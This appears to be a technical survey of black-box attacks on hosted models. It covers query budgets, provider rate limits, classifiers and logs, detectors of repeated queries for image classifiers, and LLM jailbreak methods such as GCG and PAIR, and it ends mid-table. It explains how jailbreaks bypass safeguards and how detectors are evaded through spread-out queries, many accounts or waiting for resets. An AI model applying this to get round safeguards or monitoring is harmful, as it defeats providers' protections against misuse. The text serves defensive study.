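# Query efficiency in black-box attacks on hosted generative models, and how repeated queries are detected

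## What an attacker sees of a hosted model, and what a query is

A hosted generative model runs on its provider's computers, and outsiders use it over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their large language models this way. A customer sends text, sometimes with images or files, and receives text back. The model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, stay with the provider. Security researchers call this black-box access, meaning that a person can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but not its weights or internal states.

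Providers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or dangerous laboratory methods, and also run separate filters. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards exist to prevent. An attacker with black-box access cannot inspect the model's internals to find one, so they have to send inputs and look at the outputs, usually many times. Each attempt may work, but it also passes through systems the provider controls, where the provider can record it. Researchers first studied this trade-off on image classifiers in the 2010s. They have since studied it on language models, where the attacker wants a harmful answer instead of a wrong label.

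In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that a black-box attacker can read refusals, adapt the next prompt, and practise on a surrogate, which is another model that stands in for the target. A white-box attacker, by contrast, has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a given answer. An attack counts as successful only if the response does what the original harmful request asked for, so getting past a refusal is not enough. A judge compares the response with that request and ignores the prompt the attacker sent, because rewriting may have disguised the intent beyond recognition.

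A query, or target call, is one input to the attacked model, which returns one response or one block. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for comparing jailbreak attacks on equal terms, counts every independently generated response as one target call, even when one batched request returns several. It counts attacker calls separately. These go to a helper model that the attacker runs to write or revise prompts, and the attacked provider does not see them. *Fair ASR* treats target calls as the scarce resource for three reasons. They run into quotas, abuse detection and suspensions, every black-box attack must make them, and anyone can count them, whereas outsiders can only estimate the computing power behind a closed model's answer.

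A single-shot attack sends only one prepared prompt. An iterative attack uses earlier responses to choose its next prompt. Repeated sampling sends variants of a prompt until one succeeds, without using the responses to choose later variants.

### The path of a request

People reach a hosted model through a chat product, such as ChatGPT or the Claude app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests directly. The stages below apply to both and happen roughly in this order, though some checks run while the model is writing.

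The provider first identifies whose request it is. In a chat product, it uses the user's login. On an API, it uses a key that belongs to a customer organisation, which may serve thousands of users through that one key. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for each end user that makes it possible to trace activity to one person. The provider attaches whatever it later records about the request to this identity.

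According to its *Rate limits* page, OpenAI caps requests and tokens (word fragments) per minute and per day, for the organisation and the project but not for the individual user. Whichever cap is reached first applies, so 20 very short requests use up a limit of 20 requests a minute. The caps usually rise as the customer spends more. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes a similar scheme, with limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A caller who exceeds a limit gets a 429 error, and at OpenAI unsuccessful requests also count towards the per-minute limit. These limits apply regardless of what a request is about. At 60 requests a minute, a sample value in OpenAI's documentation, a hundred queries take less than two minutes, so a rate limit alone is a weak obstacle to a small attack.

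The provider then inspects the content with a safety classifier, a separate model that assesses whether an input or output is harmful and can block it. Anthropic runs such classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes sorting requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. When a classifier classifies an interaction as suspicious or harmful, the provider can record that result as a flag, and an account that collects flags can lose its access.

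If nothing has stopped the request, the model generates an answer, and it may still decline in words. Such a refusal is text that the model wrote. A block is different: a classifier ends the exchange. (Anthropic's API muddies this by giving classifier blocks the label "refusal".)

Classifiers also check the output. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes cyber and biology misuse classifiers that run as the model generates and sometimes pause it mid-answer for several seconds. If the answer fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown", according to OpenAI's help centre.

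What a blocked caller receives depends on whether they use the API or the chat product. On the API, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the caller receives a technically successful response with a stop reason, usually the policy area concerned, and a short explanation. The block can come before any output or partway through. In the chat product, Anthropic by default re-runs a blocked Fable request on one of its Opus models and labels the reply with that model's name. This slightly complicates counting, because one message becomes two queries to different models, and only the first goes to the model under attack. API customers can opt into the same arrangement, in which case Anthropic itemises each attempt and counts it against the limits of the model that ran it.

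Providers keep records of these queries. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Customers can apply to have their content left out of the logs, an arrangement called zero data retention. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention, except for some organisations that it notifies individually. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists retention periods of up to two years for conversations flagged by a classifier and up to seven years for their classification scores.

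### What an attacker learns from a response

The most useful feedback is numerical. Some APIs can return the probability that the model assigned to each token along with the text. An attacker with these probabilities may notice that a changed prompt made a compliant answer slightly more likely, even though the model still refused, so failed queries help the attacker decide how to change the prompt next. Xu and colleagues say attacks on such signals are popular because exposed diagnostics "give highly informative feedback, making search efficient".

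Access to these probabilities seems to have narrowed. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models" (models that work through a problem before answering), although the same user still got some from GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6, its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, cannot run with reasoning switched off. If the older restriction still applies, Astra returns no probabilities, but this is an inference from two separate documents.

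When the model returns no numbers, the full text of an answer is the next most useful feedback. It shows whether the model complied in part, misunderstood the request or objected to one element of it, and an iterative attack can use all of that in its next prompt. Refusals are often formulaic and may reveal little beyond the fact that the attempt failed. The least useful feedback is a signal that shows only whether something was blocked.

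Such a signal carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If 99 prompts in 100 are blocked, the average reply carries about 0.08 bits, because the attacker could nearly always have guessed it.

Actual services mostly return a little more than this. Anthropic's block names one of five policy areas, or none. Counting the unblocked outcome, there are seven possibilities, or at most 2.8 bits. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists reason codes for a blocked prompt, and the Gemini API also provides safety ratings for the response. These details are useful to honest customers, but attackers receive them too. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, beneficial life sciences work can trigger its biology classifier, and a developer whose software keeps failing for that reason needs to find out.

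One bit per query can be enough for an attack to succeed. Computer security researchers have long studied this situation under the name of oracle attacks. The "oracle" is any part of a system that gives a yes-or-no indication of whether an attacker is getting closer, and the attacker combines it with a systematic search. The textbook case is the padding oracle. Some encryption schemes fill up the end of a message with padding, and some servers have revealed only whether an incoming message's padding was valid. That was enough to recover a 16-byte block of the secret text one byte at a time. With at most 256 possibilities per byte, the search takes roughly 4,000 queries in the worst case, whereas guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among 2^128 values. Even an unreliable oracle is often enough if its answers are weakly correlated with the truth, though the attack then takes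 more queries.

A padding oracle is so effective because the secret splits into small pieces that the attacker can confirm separately. The search for a jailbreak may not split up this way, so the comparison is limited.

A provider can also change the oracle's answers during a search. After a high volume of recent risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on every request from the account, regardless of subject. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, cyber_policy, that callers receive once suspicious activity has passed a threshold and OpenAI has suspended their access to the model. The error then reflects the account's history more than the latest prompt. Providers can also charge for blocked requests. Anthropic does so in three of its five policy areas, including biology, when it blocks a request before any output, "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's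 safeguards at scale". Every blocked request also counts against the caller's rate limit, billed or not.

### Queries to success

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. On its own this number hides how many tries the attacker had. He and colleagues therefore fix a query budget B, the largest number of queries that an attack may spend on one request, and report ASR@B, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B queries. Let s_i(B) be 1 if any of the first B responses to request i succeeds, and 0 otherwise. For m requests,

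ASR@B = (1/m) × [s_1(B) + s_2(B) + … + s_m(B)].

The companion measure is the average number of target calls. A request that first succeeds at call b counts as b, and a request that never succeeds counts as the full budget B. Suppose an attack with a budget of 20 tries four requests, succeeds on three of them at calls 1, 5 and 18, and fails on the fourth. Its ASR@5 is 50% and its ASR@20 is 75%. The average number of target calls is (1 + 5 + 18 + 20)/4 = 11. Averaging over only the successes would give 8, which makes the attack look more efficient than it was because it leaves out the request that used the most calls.

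How should success grow with the number of tries? The simplest model supposes that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If every attempt independently has the same chance p of success, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success is 1/p, or 100 when p is 0.01. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 20 attempts and 63% after 100. It reaches 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. A study that stopped each run at 100 attempts would report an average of only about 63 target calls, because the cap shortens the longest runs. Real attempts vary, and some requests are far harder than others, so the formula is more a baseline for comparison than a forecast.

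The same arithmetic applies to the provider's records, because the attempts that raise the chance of success also add to the evidence against the account. With p = 0.01, the attacker fails 99 times on average before succeeding. If a classifier flags one failure in ten, the account has about ten flags by then. Each attempt has a 0.01 chance of succeeding and a 0.099 chance of being a flagged failure, so whichever of these happens next is a flag with probability 0.099/0.109, or about 91%. If the provider closes the account at the k-th flag, the attacker succeeds before the ban with probability 1 − (0.099/0.109)^k. That is roughly 62% if the provider waits for ten flags, 25% if it waits for three, and 9% if it acts on the first. The flag rate and thresholds are invented, and an actual provider also has to consider the innocent customers it would ban at k = 1. But the spread shows that an attack's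 success rate means little without knowing how long the provider will let the attack run.

That calculation treats each query separately, but a provider can examine them together. Anthropic writes in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests", giving the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, a form of repeated sampling that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. A query that was not flagged when it arrived can still count against the account when the provider reviews it with the others.

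## 2016–2024: query-based attacks on image classifiers and the first detectors of repeated queries

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "screw", and some classifiers also return a probability for every possible label. Researchers in the 2010s found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier return the wrong label. A picture altered in this way is an adversarial example. If f is the classifier and x the original picture, it is a picture x′ for which

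f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ε limits the size of the change. Most of the tests below scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set ε at 0.05. On one common measure, this means that no pixel value may move by more than a twentieth of its range. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the target label changes as each pixel value changes. They adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises that probability, and repeat. An attacker with only black-box access has to estimate the gradient by sending altered images and comparing the model's outputs.

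### What a gradient costs

The plainest method is finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h and records the probability p of the wanted label, then lowers the same value by h and records it again:

∂p/∂x_i ≈ [p(x + h·e_i) − p(x − h·e_i)] / 2h,

where e_i stands for a change to the i-th value alone. That is two queries per value. A colour picture 299 pixels square has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and the attacker has then moved the picture by a single step. In 2019 Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 queries a minute per user and charged $1.50 per thousand, according to Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. At those rates, one gradient would have taken about five hours and cost about $800.

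ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), a 2017 attack, estimated gradients one coordinate at a time. It saved queries by updating randomly chosen coordinates instead of estimating the gradient for all of them before each update.

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues introduced the NES attack, named after natural evolution strategies, which needs far fewer queries. The attacker adds random noise to all the pixel values at once and observes how the probability changes, so a step no longer needs two queries for each pixel value. After trying several noise patterns, the attacker estimates the gradient by averaging them, giving more weight to those that helped. A single estimate may point well away from the true gradient, but the attacker only needs most steps to go roughly the right way.

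NES also works when the service returns only a label, though it needs more queries. The attacker sends many slightly different versions of a picture and uses the share that receive the wanted label to estimate the missing probability. With the default settings that Chen and colleagues used, each probability estimate takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate uses four of them, for a total of 200 queries per step. Finite differences would need 6,144 queries per step even on the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class test set, and would also need the probabilities.

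The Boundary Attack uses only the classifier's labels, not gradients. It starts from an image that already has the desired wrong label but looks nothing like the original. It then alternates between a sideways step that keeps the label and a small step towards the original, until the two images are close enough. HopSkipJump speeds this up by using binary search to find the border between two labels and estimating a gradient there to choose the next direction. The Square Attack of 2020 goes back to using probabilities, but it tries random changes and keeps those that help.

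Li, Shan and colleagues (*Blacklight*, 2020) and Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Query Provenance Analysis*, 2024) built detectors and also measured how many queries these attacks needed. Their counts for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, are as follows.

| Attack | Feedback used | Li, Shan and colleagues: median queries, all targeted (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Li, Zhang and colleagues: average queries (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) |
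|---|---|---|---|
| NES | probabilities | 1,961 / 10,213 | 707 / 14,324 (targeted) |
| NES, label-only | label | 6,447 / fewer than half finished within 100,000 | not tested |
| Boundary | label | 2,076 / 69,509 | 605 / 6,468 (untargeted) |
| HopSkipJump | label | 957 / 12,625 | 1,246 / 13,237 (targeted) |
| Square | probabilities | not tested | 390 / 346 (untargeted) |

Without the classifier's probabilities, the median query count for NES on CIFAR-10 more than triples, and most ImageNet runs do not finish within 100,000 queries. HopSkipJump recovers much of this lost efficiency using only labels, so hiding the probabilities protects the provider less than the two NES rows suggest.

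These counts depend heavily on the set-up. When Chen and colleagues ran label-only NES on CIFAR-10 with the attack's default settings, it needed 325,200 queries on average, about 50 times the median in the table. The low figures for Square come from untargeted attacks, which are easier than targeted ones.

### Searching on a copy instead

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, calculates an adversarial example from the substitute's gradients, and sends the finished picture to the target, which avoids the search on the target. This often works because a picture that fools one model tends to fool others trained for the same task. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated the approach in 2016 on small models. Some versions query the target to label training pictures for the substitute, but an attacker with their own labelled data needs only one query per attempt.

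Transfer attacks are much worse at producing a chosen label than at producing any wrong label. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 under generous conditions, using a substitute trained on the same pictures and with the same settings as the target. One standard method succeeded 59.1% of the time when any wrong label would do, but only 18.8% when it had to produce a particular one. With ten classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of nine labels instead of just one.

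A provider can also defend its classifier without monitoring, by training it on adversarial examples made with other models. In the same test, this method, called ensemble adversarial training, cut the two success rates to 16.4% and 1.0%, but it raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label therefore usually has to query the target itself many times.

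### The 2019 stateful detector

Those queries look alike because an attacker estimating a gradient has to sample close to the current image, each step is small, and the final image has to lie within ε of the original. On ImageNet, Li, Shan and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly paired ordinary images. A detector that examines one image at a time cannot use this similarity, and researchers had already found it very hard to recognise adversarial examples individually.

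Chen and colleagues proposed keeping a history of each account's queries and looking for this pattern, which is the idea behind stateful detection. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It runs each incoming picture through a similarity encoder E, a small neural network that turns the picture into 256 numbers. The team trained the encoder to give similar numbers to a picture and a slightly altered copy, and distant numbers to two unrelated pictures.
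2. It finds the k = 50 stored queries from the same account that are nearest to the new query q, and averages their distances: D(q) = (1/k) × Σ ‖E(q) − E(q_j)‖, summed over those k neighbours.
3. If D(q) falls below a threshold, it flags the query. The team set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures if they arrived in random order.
4. The provider clears the account's stored queries and closes the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries.

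The detector uses a trained encoder instead of comparing pixels because shifting a picture slightly changes nearly every pixel value, although a person would see the same picture. In tests where attackers altered their pictures heavily between queries, the encoder produced roughly four to eight times as many detections as pixel distance. With an encoder, the provider also doesn't have to store customers' actual pictures. Setting k = 50 was a compromise. Comparing with more neighbours allows a more demanding threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the gain levels off at about 50, and the detector cannot flag anything until it has stored k queries.

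The team ran unmodified attacks on CIFAR-10 until they succeeded. Label-only NES triggered 6,377 detections over 325,200 queries, and the Boundary Attack triggered 288 over 14,720. Because the attacker loses an account with each detection, a single adversarial image would need hundreds or thousands of accounts. Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate the design allows, because the detector must store 50 images before it can judge the next one and clears its store after each detection.

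Attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it did better, but the most effective attack the team found still triggered 97 detections per adversarial picture. The team estimated that if the provider kept 100 hours of history, an attacker using a single account would need over a year to produce one picture without triggering a detection, even if they knew in advance which queries the detector would flag. Storing that history would cost the provider at most $0.14 a month per user.

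When a provider closes an account, the attacker also learns that the last few pictures were too similar. This is a weak form of the oracle described earlier. Chen and colleagues calculated that it reveals about 5.6 bits per account, too little to be useful without thousands of accounts. Delaying the ban can reduce the leak, but it gives the attacker extra queries on each account. In one schedule the team considered, the delay cut the leak to about 4.4 bits but could halve the number of accounts that a direct attack needs.

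The detector cannot detect transfer attacks. It also cannot stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified picture. The classifier was wrong about 8% of the time, so they could send about 13 unrelated pictures and expect one error. The team tested only services that return labels, and had some evidence that returning probabilities would make detection harder.

The false-positive rate is a more awkward problem. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million ordinary pictures a day would flag about a thousand of them, and the prescribed response to a flag is to close the account. The 0.1% rate also comes from unrelated pictures in random order, whereas actual customers send several photographs of the same object, or frames from one video, which resemble each other.

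### Blacklight and comparison across accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers can easily replace banned accounts, since earlier measurements had found that online attackers commonly run many fake accounts. An attacker who loses an account keeps the latest version of the altered picture and can continue from another account with an empty history. Blacklight therefore compares each query with recent queries from all accounts.

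The team estimates that comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel would take 23 minutes. Blacklight needs a much faster comparison, so it uses hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short, random-looking value. Identical inputs always give the same value, and nobody can work out the input from the value.

Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on a scale of 0 to 255, which erases most of the tiny changes that attacks make. It then lays the values out in one row and hashes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs. Blacklight sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of these match the fingerprint of any stored query, it flags the new one.

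A small change to the picture leaves most of the fingerprint intact, because changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. If two pictures share a proportion r of their hashes, about 50r of the fingerprint values will match, so the threshold of 25 corresponds to sharing about half. An attacker cannot predict which hashes will be in the fingerprint, because the provider mixes a secret random value into the hash function and changes it at every reset. A program can look up matching hashes directly without going through every stored picture, so the search takes about the same time however many there are. The fingerprints of a million queries take up about 2 GB.

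Blacklight responds more mildly than the 2019 design. It rejects the flagged query but leaves the account open, so an honest customer flagged by mistake loses one answer. The team considered giving attackers misleading answers but decided against it, partly because of the extra computation and record-keeping. Rejection stops an attack only if the detector flags most of its queries, since answers to a few unflagged queries are enough to keep the search going. The important measure is therefore coverage, the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags.

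The team tested five attacks on datasets of handwritten digits and traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each combination of attack and dataset, it ran 100 targeted attacks (50 for ImageNet), each limited to 100,000 queries. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. For four of the attacks, it first flagged a query after two to seven queries on average, and it flagged more than 95% of all queries. The Boundary Attack took 19 to 48 queries to detect, and Blacklight flagged between 62% and 95% of its queries. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false-positive rate on the ordinary test images was below 0.1%.

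Li, Shan and colleagues also ran the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. It flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and attackers who continued after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the detector clears its history after each detection and so can flag only about one query in 51, or 2%. It relied on the cost of new accounts to stop the attacker. But newer attacks need fewer accounts, which weakens that defence. HopSkipJump's median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10 would mean only about 19 closed accounts, compared with 288 for the Boundary Attack in the 2019 test.

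Blacklight was also tested on recorded attacks thinned to a few evenly spaced queries, to simulate more efficient attacks. With 50 queries left, it still detected every NES, ECO (another score-based attack) and HopSkipJump sequence and 89% of the Boundary sequences. With ten left, it detected 100% of the sequences for ECO, 95% for NES with probabilities, 91% for HopSkipJump, 48% for Boundary and 31% for label-only NES. No actual attack in these tests succeeded with so few queries, but the simulation suggests that a defence based on repetition becomes unreliable somewhere around ten queries, depending on the attack.

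Blacklight eventually has to delete old fingerprints, and the suggested schedule is daily. An attacker could wait for each reset, but even the fastest attack would then need an average of about 1,092 resets, or three years, to alter one CIFAR-10 image.

### Objections and later detectors

Later work showed that attackers can defeat a fixed similarity threshold by adapting to the detector's decisions. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, such attackers succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% of the time against PIHA, a hash-based detector from 2023.

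The obvious reply is to make the detector stricter, so that it also flags pictures that are less alike. The cost of this is the subject of Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. In their simplest model, a detector rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags a query whose rounded values match those of an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β. For a "picture" with a single value, the detection rate has a ceiling:

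detection rate ≤ 1 − 2[1 − Φ(1/(2β))] × (1 − F),

where F is the false-positive rate and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With β = 0.5 and F = 0.1%, the ceiling is 68%. Accepting a false-positive rate of 5% raises it only to 70%, while doubling the noise lowers it to 38%. In this model, then, the spread of the attacker's queries matters far more than the provider's tolerance for false alarms.

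This formula is of little use for actual pictures. The published version raises the factor 2[1 − Φ(1/(2β))] to the power of the number of pixel values. With 3,072 values, the result is practically zero, so the ceiling is practically 100% and rules nothing out. The paper's general argument is more helpful. To avoid flagging honest customers, a provider has to set the threshold below the usual distance between their pictures, and it then misses any attack query that lies further away than the threshold.

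Hooda and colleagues' experiments support this. They took the methods that Blacklight and PIHA use to compare pictures and measured false positives on up to a million ordinary pictures per dataset. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary pictures, and this trade-off worsened as the attack queries spread out. But spreading the queries widely also made the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, and following those estimates did less to push the classifier towards a mistake. Even an imperfect detector can therefore force an attacker to choose between making progress and avoiding detection.

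Query provenance analysis, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues, tries to avoid this trade-off by examining groups of queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a low threshold. An attack gradually forms a large connected group, while ordinary queries mostly stay isolated or form small clusters. The method adds up the similarities of all the links in a group. A sum works better than an average because an attacker can make each pair of queries less alike, but the total still grows as the attack continues. If a group has more than 15 queries and a statistical test finds its total unusually high, a neural network that has learned the typical shapes of attacks makes the final decision.

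The team mixed six kinds of attack into ordinary pictures so that attack queries made up 1% of the traffic. On average, the method flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of ordinary ones. It first detected an attack after about 20 queries, compared with about five for Blacklight. Attackers who adapted to the detector succeeded 4.08% of the time. Their highest success rate was 20%, for Square on CIFAR-10, because that attack finished within ten queries on some pictures, which left the method only a small group of queries to detect.

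The same tests show how much a detector's score depends on the set-up. In targeted tests by its own team, Blacklight flagged 94.9% of Boundary Attack queries on ImageNet, but it flagged 3% when Li, Zhang and colleagues ran an untargeted version of the attack. When they used frames from face videos as harmless queries, Blacklight flagged 31.68% of them, PIHA 23.66% and query provenance analysis 0.23%. Blacklight's earlier false-positive rate of under 0.1% was accurate for unrelated pictures, but it is a poor guide to how often Blacklight would flag a customer who sends video.

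The newer method may perform worse on unfamiliar attacks, because its neural network learned from examples of the same attacks that the team later tested. The traffic mix in the test also favors the detector. At the same rates, ten million queries that included 100 from an attack would produce 96 correct flags and about 4,000 false ones. A provider could reasonably use such flags to reject queries or start a review, but not to ban an account for each one.

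Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add the model's output probabilities as evidence. The provider has these even if it shows customers only the label. Their detector first collects sequences of similar queries, using a fairly tolerant comparison. It then notes the label that the model gave the first picture and tracks that label's probability through the rest of the sequence. An iterative attack chooses each query based on earlier results, so this probability tends to drift. With stills from a fixed camera, it should vary without a pattern. The detector tells the two cases apart with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for correlation over time.

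On ImageNet pictures mixed with camera stills, this detector caught essentially all attack queries with a false-positive rate of 6%. Blacklight on its default settings caught 91% with a false-positive rate of 42%. When the team tuned Blacklight for accuracy, the false positives disappeared but it caught only 54% of attack queries, the same trade-off as in the 2023 analysis. The 6% is not comparable with the 0.04% above because Lee and colleagues defined the false-positive rate in this experiment as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, instead of the share of harmless queries that were flagged.

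The detector raised no false alarms in a separate test on 300 harmless sequences of 50 pictures each, including consecutive camera stills. It is less clear whether images of a car driving slowly towards a camera would trigger one, since the probability of "car" would rise steadily without any attack.

### From pictures to prompts

Some of this carries over easily to text. Blacklight's fingerprints came from text, where programmers had used them to find plagiarised source code and spam. They should work well against repeated sampling that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, since those prompts share most of their characters. Keeping a history, comparing across accounts and choosing between rejections and bans do not depend on images. It was an open question whether the detectors would work on text. Chen and colleagues suggested exploring similar ideas for other kinds of data,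 with a similarity encoder for each, and Li, Shan and colleagues left language to future work.

The main obstacle is that an attacker's prompts don't have to resemble one another. An adversarial image has to stay within ε of the original, which makes the queries similar. A jailbreak has no such limit, since only the answer matters and the prompt can be worded in any way. For example, the harmless prompts "Which medicines interact with grapefruit?" and "Gran has just started heart tablets and loves citrus at breakfast, is that all right?" share a purpose but hardly any words. A fingerprint would not link them. An encoder trained on meaning might, but it would probably also link the questions of a pharmacist who asks about drug interactions all day.

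Legitimate text queries can also be far more repetitive than legitimate image queries. A company's software may send the same long instructions with every request and change only the last few lines. If 90% of the text is identical, about 45 of 50 fingerprint values will match, well above Blacklight's threshold of 25. This is the same problem as with video frames, and it could affect a large part of an API's normal traffic.

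A provider might detect attacks whose prompts look different by checking whether its safety classifier's scores for the model's outputs drift as an account keeps rewording a request. This can only work against iterative attacks. Repeated sampling doesn't use earlier responses, so the scores would show no trend, and a detector would have to rely on the similarity of the prompts or the number of flags.

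## 2022–2024: from single jailbreak prompts to attacks that refine a prompt with feedback

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users were jailbreaking it the same day. People wrote the first jailbreak prompts by hand and shared them online. During 2023, researchers automated the search for such prompts. Some ran the search on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then sent the finished prompt to a closed model. This is a single-shot attack, as is copying a hand-written prompt from a website. Others wrote programs that query the closed model itself and revise the prompt after each refusal, which makes the attack iterative. The closed model's provider sees every step of the search in an iterative attack, but only the finished prompt in a single-shot attack.

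### Prompts prepared in advance

A typical hand-written jailbreak is a template, a long passage with a gap for the user's request. *Do Anything Now* (2023) studies jailbreak prompts found online and is named after one well-known family of them. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorts existing prompts by strategy and reports a 92-participant study of how people write them. Writers have to test their drafts of a template, usually on the target model, so the provider may have received those drafts. But the drafts came from the writers' accounts, and anyone who copies the finished template needs only one query per request.

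Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tried ten popular templates from one sharing site on 100 harmful requests. The average template worked on 56% of requests to Vicuna, a small open model, but on only 20% for GPT-3.5, 17% for Google's Gemini Pro and 3% for GPT-4. None worked on Meta's Llama-2 or on two early Claude models. These figures overstate how well a typical template works, because the team picked the most successful ones. The templates are also easy to recognise, because they are 400 to 1,000 tokens long and often reuse the same fictional characters, so a provider can find them on the same websites and filter them out.

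*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that uses an optimiser instead of a human writer. It searches for a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes a model more likely to comply when the string follows a harmful request. The search needs gradients, so it runs on open models. It tests 512 candidate strings at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, on the attacker's own hardware. The team optimised its strings on 25 requests and up to four open models, then sent them to closed models with 388 new requests.

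| Target | Request alone | With one transferred string | With up to four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four strings worked, so it is an ASR@4 for most of the targets. For PaLM-2, the team also sampled eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If every answer counts as a target call, as He and colleagues propose, the 66% success rate took up to 32 calls per request. That is still very few, and the provider could not have seen any of the 256,000 tests that came before those calls.

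An attacker who optimises a string on other models, without querying the target, gets no feedback from the target and so can't tell when to stop. Zou and colleagues found that the string became more effective against both open and closed models during the first half of a run. After that, it kept improving slightly on the open models, but its success on the closed ones began to fall.

In a small test of adaptation by hand, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. The test involved only one person and one rather weak model, but it suggests that many of the failures were near misses that a little feedback could fix.

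Prepared prompts can also become less effective over time. A string optimised only on Vicuna models worked on 34.5% of requests to the March 2023 version of GPT-4. When Chao and colleagues sent such strings to a version from January 2024, 4% worked. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) sent 50 to a version from June 2023, and none worked. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that providers had updated their models against the attack. Results for GPT-3.5 were less consistent, with success rates of 57% in one of these later tests and 8% in the other, on different versions of the model.

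Gibberish is also easy to detect. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. In Chao and colleagues' tests, one such filter cut the success rate of the transferred strings on GPT-3.5 from 57% to 1%. It checked each prompt on its own, without a history of earlier queries.

### PAIR: one model attacks another

Chao and colleagues designed PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement) to write prompts in ordinary language and correct them as it goes. It works in a loop:

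1. An attacker model, which the attacker runs, proposes a prompt for a given harmful request.
2. The target answers it.
3. A judge, which is another model, decides whether the answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, writes a short assessment of what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt.

Only step 2 queries the target. The target never receives the history of the attack, so each query looks to the provider like the start of a new conversation. By default, PAIR runs 30 separate loops, called streams, of at most three queries each, for a budget of 90 queries per request.

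The team tested PAIR on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and on 50 from AdvBench, an older set by Zou and colleagues. The attacker model was Mixtral for JailbreakBench and Vicuna for AdvBench, both open models.

| Target | JailbreakBench: success rate / queries per success | AdvBench: success rate / queries per success |
|---|---|---|
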